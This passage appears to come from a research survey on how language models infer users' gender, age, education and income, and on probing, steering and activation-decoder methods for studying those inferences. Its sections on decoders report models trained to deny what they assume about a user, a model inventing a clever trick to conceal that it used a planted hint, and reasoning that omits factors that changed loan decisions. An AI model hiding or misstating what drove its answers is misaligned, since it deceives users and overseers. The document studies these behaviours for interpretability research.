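Chen and colleagues used this kind of steering in their 2024 study of Llama-2-Chat-13B. For each of the four attributes, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. The model answered each question twice, once while steered towards one group, such as older adults, and once while steered towards a contrasting group, such as adolescents. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to the two groups. It matched nearly every pair correctly when the researchers steered with the control probes, and fewer when they used the reading probes.

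The reading probes had been better than the control probes at identifying the user, so the direction that best predicts an attribute isn't necessarily the one that most affects the answer. The control probes scored below even Garg's word counter, but their directions still changed the answers.

This experiment shows that the answers can depend on these directions. It didn't involve any surface features, and it used questions where a difference between groups was likely.

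### Measuring both links

Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), extended the work to several open chatbots and presented it as a mediation analysis with two links, from the conversation to the user model and from the user model to the answer. For the first link, they measured how the probes' readings differed between role-played users and how far deleting a single word from a user's message moved the reading. For the second, they steered the chatbots on 120 requests and compared the outputs.

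Steering had the same effects on the answers as stating the attribute in the prompt. This is a useful check because a vector that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to have the same effects as a statement such as "I'm a woman". As the researchers raised the representation of socioeconomic status step by step, the prices of the items the model suggested changed with it. They concluded that the user model had a causal role in every model they tested.

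Most emojis and typos shift a reading without moving it into another group. If answers changed only when the reading crossed a boundary, these edits would rarely affect answers through the user model. But if answers change gradually, as the prices did, even a small shift may change the answer slightly.

In a system where effects simply add up, the indirect effect is the product of the two links:

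indirect effect = change in the estimate × change in the answer per unit of estimate

Suppose typos lower the education reading by 0.5 logits, and each one-logit drop removes the formula from 8% of answers. Typos would then remove it from 4% of answers by this route. Multiplying the two links is valid only if both are measured on the same kind of prompt and the answer responds to steering as it does to a natural change. Chen and colleagues measured the first link on conversations in which role-played users showed their identity in many ways, and the second by steering on separate requests. Their results support each link but don't show how much of a typo's effect on the answer passes through both. Chen and colleagues call the analysis "delicate" because the cues are subtle and other variables can be confused with them.

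A smaller experiment in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found a similar dependence for age. Steering a model towards the correct age group made it better at acting on its inference about the user's age, and steering it away made it worse.

### When hobbies outweigh a stated identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues studied both answers and probe readings in their conversations about stereotyped or neutral items. They took most of the 404 stereotyped items from social science articles. Their simulated users mentioned one item in each of six rounds, for example by saying they often ate miso soup and asking what else to try.

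The researchers then asked direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and indirect ones, which requested something that would depend on the answer, such as a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture. A program searched the responses for words that named a group.

When users had not stated an identity, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2.4% of their answers to direct questions. Their answers to indirect questions mentioned the group more often. After conversations about stereotypically Hispanic items, 34% of Llama's answers mentioned that group and no other, compared with none after neutral conversations. For stereotypically Asian items, the share rose from 2% to 26%. One of these answers described a festival with Korean street food and K-pop.

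The probes' readings did not predict these answers well. After the conversations about stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma, but Gemma named the group in only 0.2% of its answers to indirect questions. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 25.8%. The program missed some relevant answers, because Gemma sometimes chose a fitting festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming the user's background. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to infer an effect on answers from a probe's reading alone.

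Stating a different identity at the start reduced the influence of the stereotypes but didn't remove it. When men talked to Gemma about interests associated with women, the probe classified them as female in 41.4% of cases, up from 0.2% with neutral topics. The share of indirect answers that referred only to women rose from 0.6% to 8.6%. When white users had discussed stereotypically Hispanic items with Llama, 11.4% of its answers named only Hispanic people, up from none.

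### Correcting the estimate

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct these mistakes by steering the models towards the identity the user had stated. They first checked which group's name had the highest probability in the model's output after a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". With steering, the stated group ranked first in every conversation for many of the pairings they tested, but in only 53% to 55% of Llama's conversations with non-binary users. This is an easy test because the researchers had trained the probes at the end of the same sentence.

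The answers to indirect questions are more informative. The table gives the share that mentioned only the stated group:

| Model and user | Neutral topics (%) | Stereotyped topics (%) | Stereotyped topics with steering (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, man, topics associated with women | 56.5 | 46.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemma, woman, topics associated with men | 52.0 | 41.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama, woman, topics associated with men | 59.3 | 54.2 | 86.6 |
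| Llama, white user, topics associated with Hispanic people | 90.2 | 67.4 | 76.2 |
| OLMo, white user, topics associated with Hispanic people | 12.5 | 11.5 | 91.0 |

If steering had only cancelled the stereotype, the last column would match the first. In four of these five cases it is much higher, so the models mentioned the user's identity more often than they would have in a neutral conversation. The clearest case is OLMo, where the stereotyped topics had barely changed the answers but steering still raised the share from 11.5% to 91.0%. The vector can put an identity into the answers whether or not a stereotype had removed it, so its success doesn't show that the stereotype had acted through the same direction.

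Steering worked less well for users who had not stated an identity. The researchers steered with the probes' "no information" class, hoping to return the model to a neutral estimate. In Gemma, this reduced the share of answers that followed gender stereotypes, from 40.2% to 34.6% for topics associated with women. In Llama, it raised the share that followed Hispanic stereotypes from 34.3% to 42.0%. This may be because the vector represents the absence of an introduction rather than the absence of an estimate of the user. The probe had learned the class from greetings such as "Hello, how are you doing?", in contrast to "Hello, I'm a woman".

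Very strong steering damaged the text. The researchers asked Gemma for a story about a man's favourite hobby and steered it towards "male". With N at 200, the story was fluent, but at 500 it contained phrases like "working son". At a still higher setting, it repeated a phrase about a "successful son" until it reached the length limit. The researchers had trained the probe on introductions that included "I'm a son", and the vector apparently captured some of that wording as well as the idea of a male user.

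Because the cues were all content, the results don't show whether a missing capital letter or a typo can override a stated identity.

### One emoji on a turbulent flight

The experiment with 520 minimal pairs includes one case that connects a surface feature with an answer. A user asked the small Llama model for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The gender probe classified the original message as male with a probability of 0.88. With one emoji added, the probe classified the message as female with a probability of 0.90, and the model's advice put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance.

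The author then kept the emoji in the message and steered the model back towards "male". The reading became male at 0.998, and the emphasis on anxiety disappeared. The inference explanation predicts this kind of result. The emoji's presence alone was therefore not enough to change the tone.

Converting the probabilities to logits shows how unusual the case is. With positive numbers for male, the readings were:

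- original message: ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 2.0
- with the emoji: −ln(0.90 / 0.10) = −2.2
- with the emoji and steering: ln(0.998 / 0.002) = 6.2

The emoji's shift of 4.2 logits is nearly seven times the average for an emoji, so a typical emoji might have changed the advice much less, or not at all.

The steering moved the reading by 8.4 logits, twice as far as the emoji had. Exactly reversing the emoji's effect would have returned the reading to 2.0. Instead, the steered message read as more male than one from a user who called himself a dad of three, which scored 0.996. The anxious tone might have remained if the steering had only restored the original reading.

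Another, simpler interpretation is that steering towards "male" may have made the advice calmer by removing emotion from the activations, without involving an estimate of the user's gender. Emotional language strongly moved this gender probe in the same experiments, so the probe's direction may partly represent emotion.

A fuller version of the experiment would also steer the message without the emoji to a reading of 0.90 female. If the advice then became more anxious, that would show that changing the estimate is enough to produce the effect. The experiment should also collect many answers under each condition and include pairs in which the emoji had an ordinary effect.

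### Ruling out a general disturbance

Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change its answers, so researchers can add random vectors of the same length as a control. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) included this control in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, then trained a method to reproduce the answers in a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. The method compresses an activation from the conversation into 128 numbers and writes these into the copy.

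The researchers used the result to steer the models from one answer to another, such as from "male" to "female". In Llama 3.1 8B, their method flipped 78% of answers at its best strength. Steering with the ordinary difference between average activations flipped 21%, and a random vector flipped 13%. In Qwen3 8B, the random vector flipped 27%, so the effect of a general disturbance varies by model and each experiment needs its own control.

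These are answers to questions about the user, so they show that the vector changes the stated estimate. The researchers also give examples of changed stories and film recommendations, but the percentages don't measure how the new estimate affects ordinary advice.

### Separating the attribute from tone and topic

A random vector can't reveal whether a gender vector also carries tone, because a random direction is unlikely to represent tone either. Better controls use vectors that mean something. An experimenter could steer along a direction for emotional language and see whether it changes the turbulence advice in the same way. They could also remove that direction from the gender vector before steering:

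w′ = w − (w · t) t

where t is the direction for emotional language, scaled to length 1. If w′ still removed the anxious tone, that direction couldn't be the explanation. If the effect disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model itself may represent femininity and emotional language in overlapping ways.

The vector may also change other attributes. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes changed too. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a rich user is more likely to have been to university. But an experimenter who steers a model towards "low income" and gets a simpler explanation of compound interest can't assume income is the reason.

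*UPSHIFT* (2026), which extracts a vector for each user's preferences from past conversations, proposes two further comparisons. One replaces the user's vector with another user's, and the other reverses its sign. A reversed vector changes the activations by the same amount as the original, so it should have the opposite effect if the direction matters. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a vector meant to make a model write like a user raised the average score for user-like writing from 1.51 to 3.76, and the opposite vector lowered it to 1.05. The effect was strongest in layers 11 to 13, so a failure to change the answer may only mean that the experimenter steered at the wrong layer.

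Even a vector that passes these tests may not be the one the model normally uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with the matrix J, which describes how small changes in an activation change the logits:

change in logits ≈ J v

If J v₀ = 0 for another vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and comparing outputs can't show which of them matches the model's own representation. In tests on two models with traits such as politeness and formality, adding random vectors at right angles to v barely changed the results, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. We would expect this if most random directions do very little. In the most surprising case, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but gave similar results. That could also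 happen if neither vector affected sentiment much. But the mathematical argument doesn't depend on these experiments, and it also applies to user attributes.

The choice of training data adds to the problem. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on stated cues, in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues, and tested them in three models. The probes scored at least 0.98 (macro F1) on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the models' estimates from ordinary conversations and adversarial prompts. Probes trained on those estimates scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. This second set had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, but the difference still suggests that a direction learned from statements like "I'm a woman" may poorly match the estimate a model forms from everyday messages.

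### Staying within the normal range

Steering can also produce activations that no real prompt would. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate parts of the network that play no role on ordinary prompts, so the output may change as the experimenter predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

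A convincing output is therefore not enough to show that the attribute caused the change. In one example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, strong steering produced an answer that passed the automatic check but had a distorted meaning.

The remedy is to match the dose to the natural shift. An experimenter runs both versions of a minimal pair and measures how far apart their activations are along the probe's direction. Using u for that direction, scaled to length 1, they then change the misspelled run by exactly that amount:

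h′ = h(misspelled) + [(h(tidy) − h(misspelled)) · u] u

The formula replaces one component of the activation with its value from the tidy run and leaves the rest unchanged. In the turbulence example, it would have moved the reading from −2.2 to 2.0 instead of to 6.2.

Matching the dose reduces the risk of unnatural activations but doesn't eliminate it. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Similarly, heavily misspelled text and a high estimate of education may rarely occur together in a model. Researchers should check how far the altered activations are from natural ones, as well as whether the answer changed.

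### What can change an answer and what did

Even perfect steering on a tidy prompt shows only that the user model can change an answer. To find out whether it did so for a misspelled prompt, an experimenter has to block the user model's influence while leaving the misspellings in place. Replacing the component along the probe's direction also does this. If the block is complete and the model still tells the piggy-bank story, most of the misspellings' effect probably didn't depend on the user model.

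Later layers can recompute the estimate from the misspelled words, so the experimenter may need to repeat the replacement at several layers and positions. The indirect effect will look too small if the replacement doesn't fully block the estimate, and too large if the vector also encodes tone.

An experiment could measure how much of a typo's effect passes through the user model by blocking that route in many minimal pairs, with random vectors and stated attributes for comparison.

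### Letting users see and change the estimate

Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the probes into a tool called TalkTuner, which adds a dashboard to a chat window. The dashboard shows the probes' readings of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updates them during the conversation. Users can also set an attribute, and the software then steers the model towards it.

The 19 people in the user study tried an ordinary chat window, one that displayed the readings, and one that also let them change the readings. They generally liked seeing the model's internal state, which helped them notice biased answers, and they felt more in control of the chatbot. The man who received suggestions for dresses, for example, could see how the probe had classified him. But a small study of first impressions can't show whether people would keep using such a dashboard or get better answers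 from it.

The dashboard displays a probe's reading, which may not match the user's actual attributes or what the model has inferred about them. Users can recognise only the first kind of error. If the probe outputs "female" because it detects emotional language, a man who corrects it may change the tone of the answers he receives without changing any assumption the model makes about his gender.

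Neplenbroek and colleagues' results suggest that correcting the reading by steering towards the right group may also make a model mention the user's gender or race more often than usual. Telling the model "I'm a man" is easier and, according to Chen and colleagues, has the same effect on answers as steering, but later topics can partly override the statement. One could repeat the steering throughout a conversation, but it requires access to the model's activations, so users of commercial chatbots could do it only if the provider offered such a control.

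Some users may object to an accurate estimate. A person with little money may still want to see every available flight, and an adult who left school early may want the formula for compound interest. They would need a setting that stops the model from using the estimate. The closest test so far is steering towards "no information", which made some of Llama's answers more stereotyped.

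## Can the model, or a decoder reading its activations, say what it assumed about the user?

Asking a model what it assumed about a user is unreliable. The reply depends on the wording of the question, and a model may decline to state an assumption that shapes its answers. Researchers can instead train a second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. Decoders have identified users' gender better than direct questions have, but a decoder may also recover the user's words from the activations and infer the answer from them itself. None of the decoder tests isolates spelling, capitalization or register.

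### Asking who wrote a text

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, and state their confidence. The exam question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The boy wrote in formal, abstract language, while the man mentioned hockey tickets. In most sessions, the models then learned who had written each answer and had to explain their choices.

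| Model | Correct matches (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Boy's answer attributed to an adult (%) | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 8 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | 29 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | 50 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | 81 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | 81 | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 90 | 68 of 114 |

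Random matching would get 33% right. The percentages come from sessions in which the models had no background information, while the last column also covers sessions in which they had some.

A model's stated guess depends on the question as well as the text. Mentioning a community-college exam in the prompt lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. A reminder that people adapt their style to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. When the models had to estimate the boy's age without a list of writers, none was right more than a third of the time, even when guesses within three years counted as correct.

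DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in its explanations far more often than the other models, yet it was the least accurate and most confident. Each session started afresh, so it couldn't learn from these explanations, but the result still shows that a fluent explanation of a mistake isn't a sign of good judgement.

The model's explanation also isn't good evidence of what caused the mistake. A model that has been told a teenager wrote the most formal answer can cite a stereotype about formality to explain its error, whether or not that stereotype caused it. The three texts also differ in subject, so the experiment can't separate the effect of register from the effect of a subject such as hockey.

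### Guesses without any evidence

Some of what a model says about a user is a default that it would apply to almost anyone. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" They told the models to infer the writer's gender, race, education, socioeconomic status and location. Each attribute had two possible values, and a model could also say that it couldn't tell. The main measure was

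response rate = questions for which the model names a value / all questions

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 gave a value for nearly every question and attribute, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most guesses were that the writer was male, White, urban, highly educated and of high socioeconomic status. The small Llama model that leaned towards "male" after neutral messages may have had a similar default. If a model labels the writer of a misspelled question male, the misspelling may not have caused the guess, so an experimenter also needs to ask about the correctly spelled version.

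Some models described their guesses as speculative or biased but made them anyway. Several treated technical, analytical language as a sign of a male writer, even while stating that tone shouldn't indicate gender. Instructing the models to abstain removed most of the guesses. But the instruction may change only what a model says, not its internal estimate or any influence that estimate has on its answers.

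Panda and colleagues also tested whether the model's guesses about gender matched the assumptions in its ordinary answers. They compared its answer to a neutral question with its answers when the prompt specified a man or a woman, and report that the neutral answer was closer to the one for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the average distance from the neutral answer was 0.93 for the answer specifying a man and 0.96 for the answer specifying a woman.

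These figures are hard to interpret. If they are cosine distances, where 0 means identical in meaning and 1 means unrelated, they would imply that the model's answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. If they are similarities, the finding is reversed. Unless they are another kind of distance, they are weak evidence that the guesses affect ordinary answers.

### Whether the stated reasoning mentions the cue

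Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which could reveal an assumption without anyone asking about it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how often this reasoning mentions a factor that changes the decision. Seven models judged job, loan or university applications. Another language model wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, such as the applicant's religion.

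The researchers concentrated on pairs in which the decision changed. They flagged a factor as an unstated influence if it met two conditions:

- Changes in one direction significantly outnumbered changes in the other.
- The model cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of these pairs.

A sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, a net gain of about 93 approvals in 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it gave arguments that would each look reasonable on their own. It rejected one, calling the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, reasoning that good creditworthiness outweighed the debts.

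The flagged factors included writing formality and English proficiency, so a model's reasoning can omit a surface feature that affects its decision. But models often do mention such influences. When a factor flagged for one model didn't qualify for another, 83% of the time it was because the second model had cited it too often.

This method shows that a factor matters, but not how. Formal writing might lead a model to infer that an applicant is well educated, or it might sound more convincing. The models were also judging the writers as applicants, not advising them as users, so the experiment doesn't directly test what the models assume about their users.

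### Training a model to read activations

An activation decoder doesn't rely on the original model's willingness to describe its assumptions. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained one in four steps:

1. Put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before an ordinary request, for instance "What color is the sky?"
2. Run the original model and save its activations, in many examples only at the tokens of the request.
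3. Have another language model write questions and answers about the instruction. For the question "What is the model's goal?", the answer might be "To sail the Seven Seas."
4. Insert the saved activations into a copy of the original model, add the question, and train the copy to produce the answer.

The training adjusts the copy to maximise

log P(answer | saved activations, question)

Step 2 leaves out the instruction's tokens so that the decoder can't simply read "Be a pirate". The later tokens still carry information about the instruction because attention has passed it to them. Pan and colleagues saved activations from layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, where they expected rich information about meaning, and inserted them at the bottom of the copy so that all its layers could process them.

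In one test, a hidden instruction told the original model to impersonate one of 25 scientists. The decoder identified the scientist from activations at the user's messages with accuracy 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4 achieved from the whole conversation. The activations evidently contained information that was hard to recover from the visible text.

The training labels describe the instruction and a response that another model wrote to it, so they may not match what the original model represents. Pan and colleagues warn that this mismatch could train a decoder to invent answers.

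### What an answer takes for granted

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research lab Transluce adapted the method to study what a model assumes about its user. They needed labels for these assumptions, which may differ from the truth, so they looked at what the model's answers presuppose. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as someone in Japan. Choi and colleagues call such an assumption a revealed belief.

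They measured it by sampling several answers and asking GPT-4.1-mini which value of the attribute each answer assumed. They repeated the question with the options in different orders and averaged the probabilities:

revealed belief in a value = average P(judge chooses that value)

Their main training set, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes. In each example, a hidden instruction gives a fact about the user, such as exercising a few times a month. The user then asks something for which the fact matters, such as how many calories to eat.

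Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the fact and its probability was at least 0.01 higher with the instruction than without it. The second condition excludes default assumptions, such as that users live in the United States. Suppose the judge's probability for "United States" is 0.90 with an instruction saying that the user lives there and 0.895 without it. The example is excluded because the model would have made nearly the same assumption anyway.

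For Llama 3.1 8B, 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed, about one in five, so the decoder learned only from cases in which the answers clearly depended on the fact. It received only the activations at the user's question, not those at the hidden instruction.

Choi and colleagues evaluated the decoder on consistency and control. Consistency means that its description of the user matches the revealed belief. Control means that altering the activations until the decoder describes a different user also changes the model's own answers to match.

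### Real users and their true gender

PRISM is a collection of real chatbot conversations with people who also completed a survey about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified users' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. For the 70B version, the decoder's accuracy was 47%, while asking the model gave 26% with free answers and 6% with multiple choice.

None of these scores is high. If men and women were equally common, giving the same answer every time would score about 0.50. The 70B model's scores of 0.26 and 0.06 are so low that it probably avoided answering "male" or "female", rather than guessing wrongly. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking the model may become less reliable as models become more capable, but this comparison involves only two models.

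The decoder matched the 8B model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases. To measure that belief, the researchers ended each conversation with a request for either a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life or an obituary. They kept only the conversations for which both requests produced the same gender. Asking for a story about the user didn't work because the main character was almost always a woman. They found no suitable requests for the 70B model, or for attributes other than gender.

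The beliefs a model reveals therefore depend on the follow-up question too. Writing an obituary also more or less forces the model to choose a gender, even if gender played no part in its earlier advice. The SynthSys questions are closer to ordinary use because the model can answer them without mentioning the attribute.

### Why true labels can miss an assumption

The decoder also predicted the 8B model's revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders. A probe trained on true labels can miss what the model assumes. Suppose 50 men and 50 women all end their messages with an emoji, and the model treats all 100 as women. The probe would learn to ignore the emoji, because the emoji doesn't distinguish the men from the women, and would therefore miss an assumption that affects the answers to all 50 men.

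With revealed beliefs as labels, the training data would mark all 100 users as female. If the same model treated users without emojis as men, the probe could learn that the emoji matters. The probe would then predict users' actual gender less accurately but better explain the model's answers.

The labels may not account for all of the decoder's advantage. The probe received activations from five tokens after the message, whereas the decoder could use the user's entire last message. The decoder is also a full language model, so it can combine information in ways that a linear probe can't.

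### Reading well but steering poorly

To test whether they could control the model, Choi and colleagues changed the activations until the decoder gave a new answer. For example, when the model had inferred that a user was Swiss, they calculated which small change would most increase the decoder's probability of answering "Lebanon", made that change and repeated the process 20 times. They then put the altered activations back into the original model.

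They compared two decoders. One received activations from layer 15 and inserted them at the bottom of the copy. The other received activations from every layer and inserted each at the corresponding layer. Neither was clearly better at reading the user's attributes, but the all-layer decoder gave more control over the original model's answers. Its own answer changed almost immediately, and the model's answers gradually followed. The single-layer decoder's answer changed in much the same way, but the model's answers changed far less.

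One possible reason is that by layer 15, attention has already carried information about the user from the message to the position where the answer begins, so changing the message's activations at that layer would come too late. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a third decoder also read attributes well and steered poorly, even though it used the vectors that attention heads match and copy at every layer.

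The procedure may instead have found changes that affect the decoder but not the parts of the activation the original model uses. Decoders trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data read users' descriptions of themselves almost perfectly but steered worse than those trained on SynthSys. Accurate reading didn't guarantee effective steering for the probes in the dashboard study either.

### Checking the decoder against neurons

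Choi and colleagues then changed the original model without using the decoder. They gave it first-person descriptions containing stereotypical clues, such as being unable to start the day without kimchi stew, and had it fill in a Wikipedia-style summary of the user after each one. They traced which neurons influenced the country it named, and selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

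Pushing each group harder towards extreme values while the model processed the user's message made the model more likely to name the corresponding country, and the decoder's answer followed fairly closely. The decoder's training included no such interventions, so this is good evidence that the decoder responds to something the model uses.

The single-layer decoder followed these changes just as well as the all-layer decoder. This suggests that it could read relevant information, and that its poor steering came from the particular changes the procedure had found. But the result covers only countries, and only neurons that the researchers selected by hand for their influence. Those neurons might represent France as a topic rather than as the user's home.

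### Decoders for any question

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders to answer a much wider range of questions. Their roughly one million training examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications of text, and predictions of the words before or after a given activation. They added each saved vector v to the decoder's own activation h at a placeholder token:

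h′ = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The formula scales the saved vector to the same length as h, so the decoder can use activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

One test used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to treat every user as the same gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. Nothing in the prompt revealed it. The oracles identified the gender better than the other interpretability methods tested. This shows that a decoder can uncover an assumption that the model denies and the text doesn't reveal. But training gave the models the same assumption about every user, so the test doesn't show that a decoder can detect an assumption a model makes because of how a user types.

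The results also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. An oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions scored 91% on this test with the best learning rate but 65% with the second best. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express uncertainty.

### When the decoder makes its own inference

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and confidently invented details when questioned further. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the decoder recovers nearby words from the activations and bases its answer on those words.

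Text inversion is a particular problem for surface features. A decoder might recover "compund intrest" from activations on the savings question and, because it is a language model itself, infer that a child wrote it, even if the original model made no such inference. Choi and colleagues' decoders began as copies of the original models, so they may draw the same conclusions as those models from the same words. Some of the 73% agreement on PRISM could have arisen this way. The neuron experiment shows that text inversion isn't the whole explanation, because the decoder's answer changed while the user's words stayed the same.

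Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions that make text inversion less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The decoder received activations from the first part only, and the question had to be hard to answer from that part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

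The new questions, together with changes to the layers, the other training data and the strength of the inserted vectors, raised the average score on the researchers' benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The questions accounted for the largest single gain. The improved decoders still frequently invented details.

Asking the same question several times can help identify correct answers. When an oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of its single answers were right. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each question and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right. But a decoder that always associates misspellings with children would give the same answer all ten times, so checking for agreement can't remove a consistent error.

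A decoder's probabilities can also contain useful information that its final answer leaves out. Some oracles answered "No" to almost every question about whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, so their accuracy was no better than chance. Yet the difference between their "Yes" and "No" logits separated cases where the model was doing this from cases where it wasn't, with an AUROC of 0.83. Researchers should therefore compare the decoder's probabilities as well as its answers across a minimal pair, since a typo may shift an estimate only slightly.

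### Tracing an answer back to concepts

A decoder's answer doesn't show which part of the activation produced it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing a narrow bottleneck between the original model and the decoder. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and the decoder receives only those. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

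Huang and colleagues first trained both parts to predict how web text continues. They then trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 attributes in SynthSys, leaving out gender and age. With enough training text, the decoder identified those two attributes about as accurately as one without the bottleneck.

The active concepts offer a partial check on the answers. In one example, a user described in an instruction as a woman asked about "brain fog", and the relevant concepts included female nouns and pronouns. For a user described as male, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person can inspect these concepts, but they are only loosely connected with the user's gender.

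In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for large prime numbers and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoders revealed the hint much more often. But their activations came from the message containing the hint, so they may have recovered its text rather than detected that the model had used it. The most successful version also ran without the bottleneck, so its answers were harder to trace.

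### A test for a single typo

In these decoder experiments, the clues about the user were mostly facts or content. SynthSys states an attribute in a hidden instruction, and the first-person descriptions mention things like food. PRISM's real conversations vary in spelling and style, but this variation is confounded with topic. Arcuschin and colleagues came closer to testing surface features by varying the formality of applications, but they examined the models' written reasoning, not their activations.

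A direct test could use the 520 minimal pairs from the earlier probe experiment. For the savings question with and without "intrest", an experimenter would compare the model's reply when asked about the user, the decoder's reply, and the belief about the user revealed by the model's further answers. To measure that belief, for example, the model might write a short biography of the user, and a judge could record the level of education it mentions. Random edits would again serve as the baseline.

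If the typo lowered the education level in both the decoder's reply and the biographies, the next step would be to rule out text inversion. The experimenter could leave "intrest" in the prompt but restore the model's estimate of the user's education to its value for the tidy version. A decoder that reads this estimate should then reply as it did for the tidy version. If it still described a user with little schooling, it would probably be responding to the misspelling itself.

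## Can a trace lead back to the training data behind the behaviour?

In one published case, researchers traced a strange behaviour through a model's activations to a plausible source in its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the foreign language well before the reply began, and Anthropic later found training examples that paired English prompts with foreign-language replies. The published accounts don't identify which features of the English text triggered the change of language, or report retraining the model without the faulty examples.

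### Describing an activation without asking a question

The wording of a question can bias a decoder trained on labelled questions. If a researcher asks whether the user is Russian, the decoder may answer yes just because that sounds plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses a few short passages of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

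The method uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the original and the estimate, averaged over many activations:

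loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these descriptions before the main training.

The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its output consists of sampled words and the error can't flow back through them. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns the reward

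reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. Suppose an activation has a strong component for "Russian". If a description that mentions Russian leaves an error of 0.2 and one that omits it leaves 0.3, training favours the first, even though nobody asked about languages. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style helps keep the descriptions readable.

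The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

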